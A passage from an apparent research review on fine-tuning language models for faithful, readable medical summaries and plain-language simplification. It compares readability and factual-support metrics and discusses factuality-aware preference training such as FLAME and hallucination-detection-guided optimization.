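| Flesch-Kincaid grade | 11.2 → 13.2 | 8.9 → 13.0 | 8.9 → 12.2 |

Estimated support (AlignScore) rose for nine of the ten models, all but Mistral Nemo. The reading grade rose for all ten, by 1.5 to 4.5 grades. That is a large increase for text meant for the public, but the models were imitating the human versions in this collection, which averaged a grade of 12.7 in Githinji and colleagues' comparison.

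Part of the gain in support may come from the model changing less of the text. Llama 3 8B's SARI score fell from 41.3 to 35.3, and its vocabulary became less familiar by the Dale-Chall formula, both of which would happen if the model kept more of the original wording. Chang and colleagues mention an earlier team that faced this problem. The original and simplified sentences share so many words that a model can learn to make few edits, so that team gave more weight in training to the words the experts had changed.

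Human ratings suggest that the loss of simplicity from fine-tuning is avoidable. In the contest, Chang and colleagues had one model merge drafts from several others. Experts rated the version with fine-tuned models higher than the version without them for accuracy (93.1 to 89.5), completeness (85.4 to 84.6), simplicity (86.4 to 82.0) and brevity (64.7 to 62.7). In the researchers' own tests, both versions had a reading grade of about 9.1. The merging model may have restored the simplicity that the fine-tuned models had lost.

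Experts' texts also contain facts from outside the source. *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries* used language models to check individual facts in medical research summaries against the title and abstract. The checkers verified 61.6% of the facts in human-written plain-language summaries and 88.9% of those in model-written ones. The human writers may have read the full article or added background, so the unverified facts are not necessarily wrong. But a model that sees only the abstract during training has to produce those extra facts from memory, as T5 did with the BBC's opening sentences.

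Removing such examples from the training data did little for Roit and colleagues. They discarded the 40% of XSum's examples that failed the entailment check and trained a model on the rest. People judged 31.3% of its summaries to be supported, compared with 27.3% for the model trained on all the examples, a difference within the margin of error.

### Preferring the more factual answer

*FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) found a similar problem in the training that turns a language model into an assistant. The usual imitation training followed by preference training did not make models more accurate and often led them to state more falsehoods. One cause was training on facts new to the model, which encouraged it to make things up. Lin and colleagues therefore accounted for factuality in both stages, using direct preference optimization in the second. The resulting models answered more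 factually and followed instructions just as well.

This supports the suspicion that ordinary training for helpfulness can do damage, and suggests that the damage is avoidable. But a model that follows instructions well doesn't necessarily write readable text. Ye and colleagues' models, which also learned from factuality scores, made fewer errors partly by leaving out detail.

*FLAME* also aims at factuality rather than faithfulness. A model trained to produce true statements might silently correct a wrong dose in a leaflet, and a pharmacist using the summary to check the leaflet would miss the mistake. Training a summarizer requires preferences based on the source. *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026) creates them automatically. A detector finds unsupported statements in a clinical summary, the model revises the summary, and the revisions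 supply the pairs for preference training. A model can pass the detector's check by either correcting a statement or deleting it, so teaching it to keep exceptions would also require checking the pairs for lost facts.
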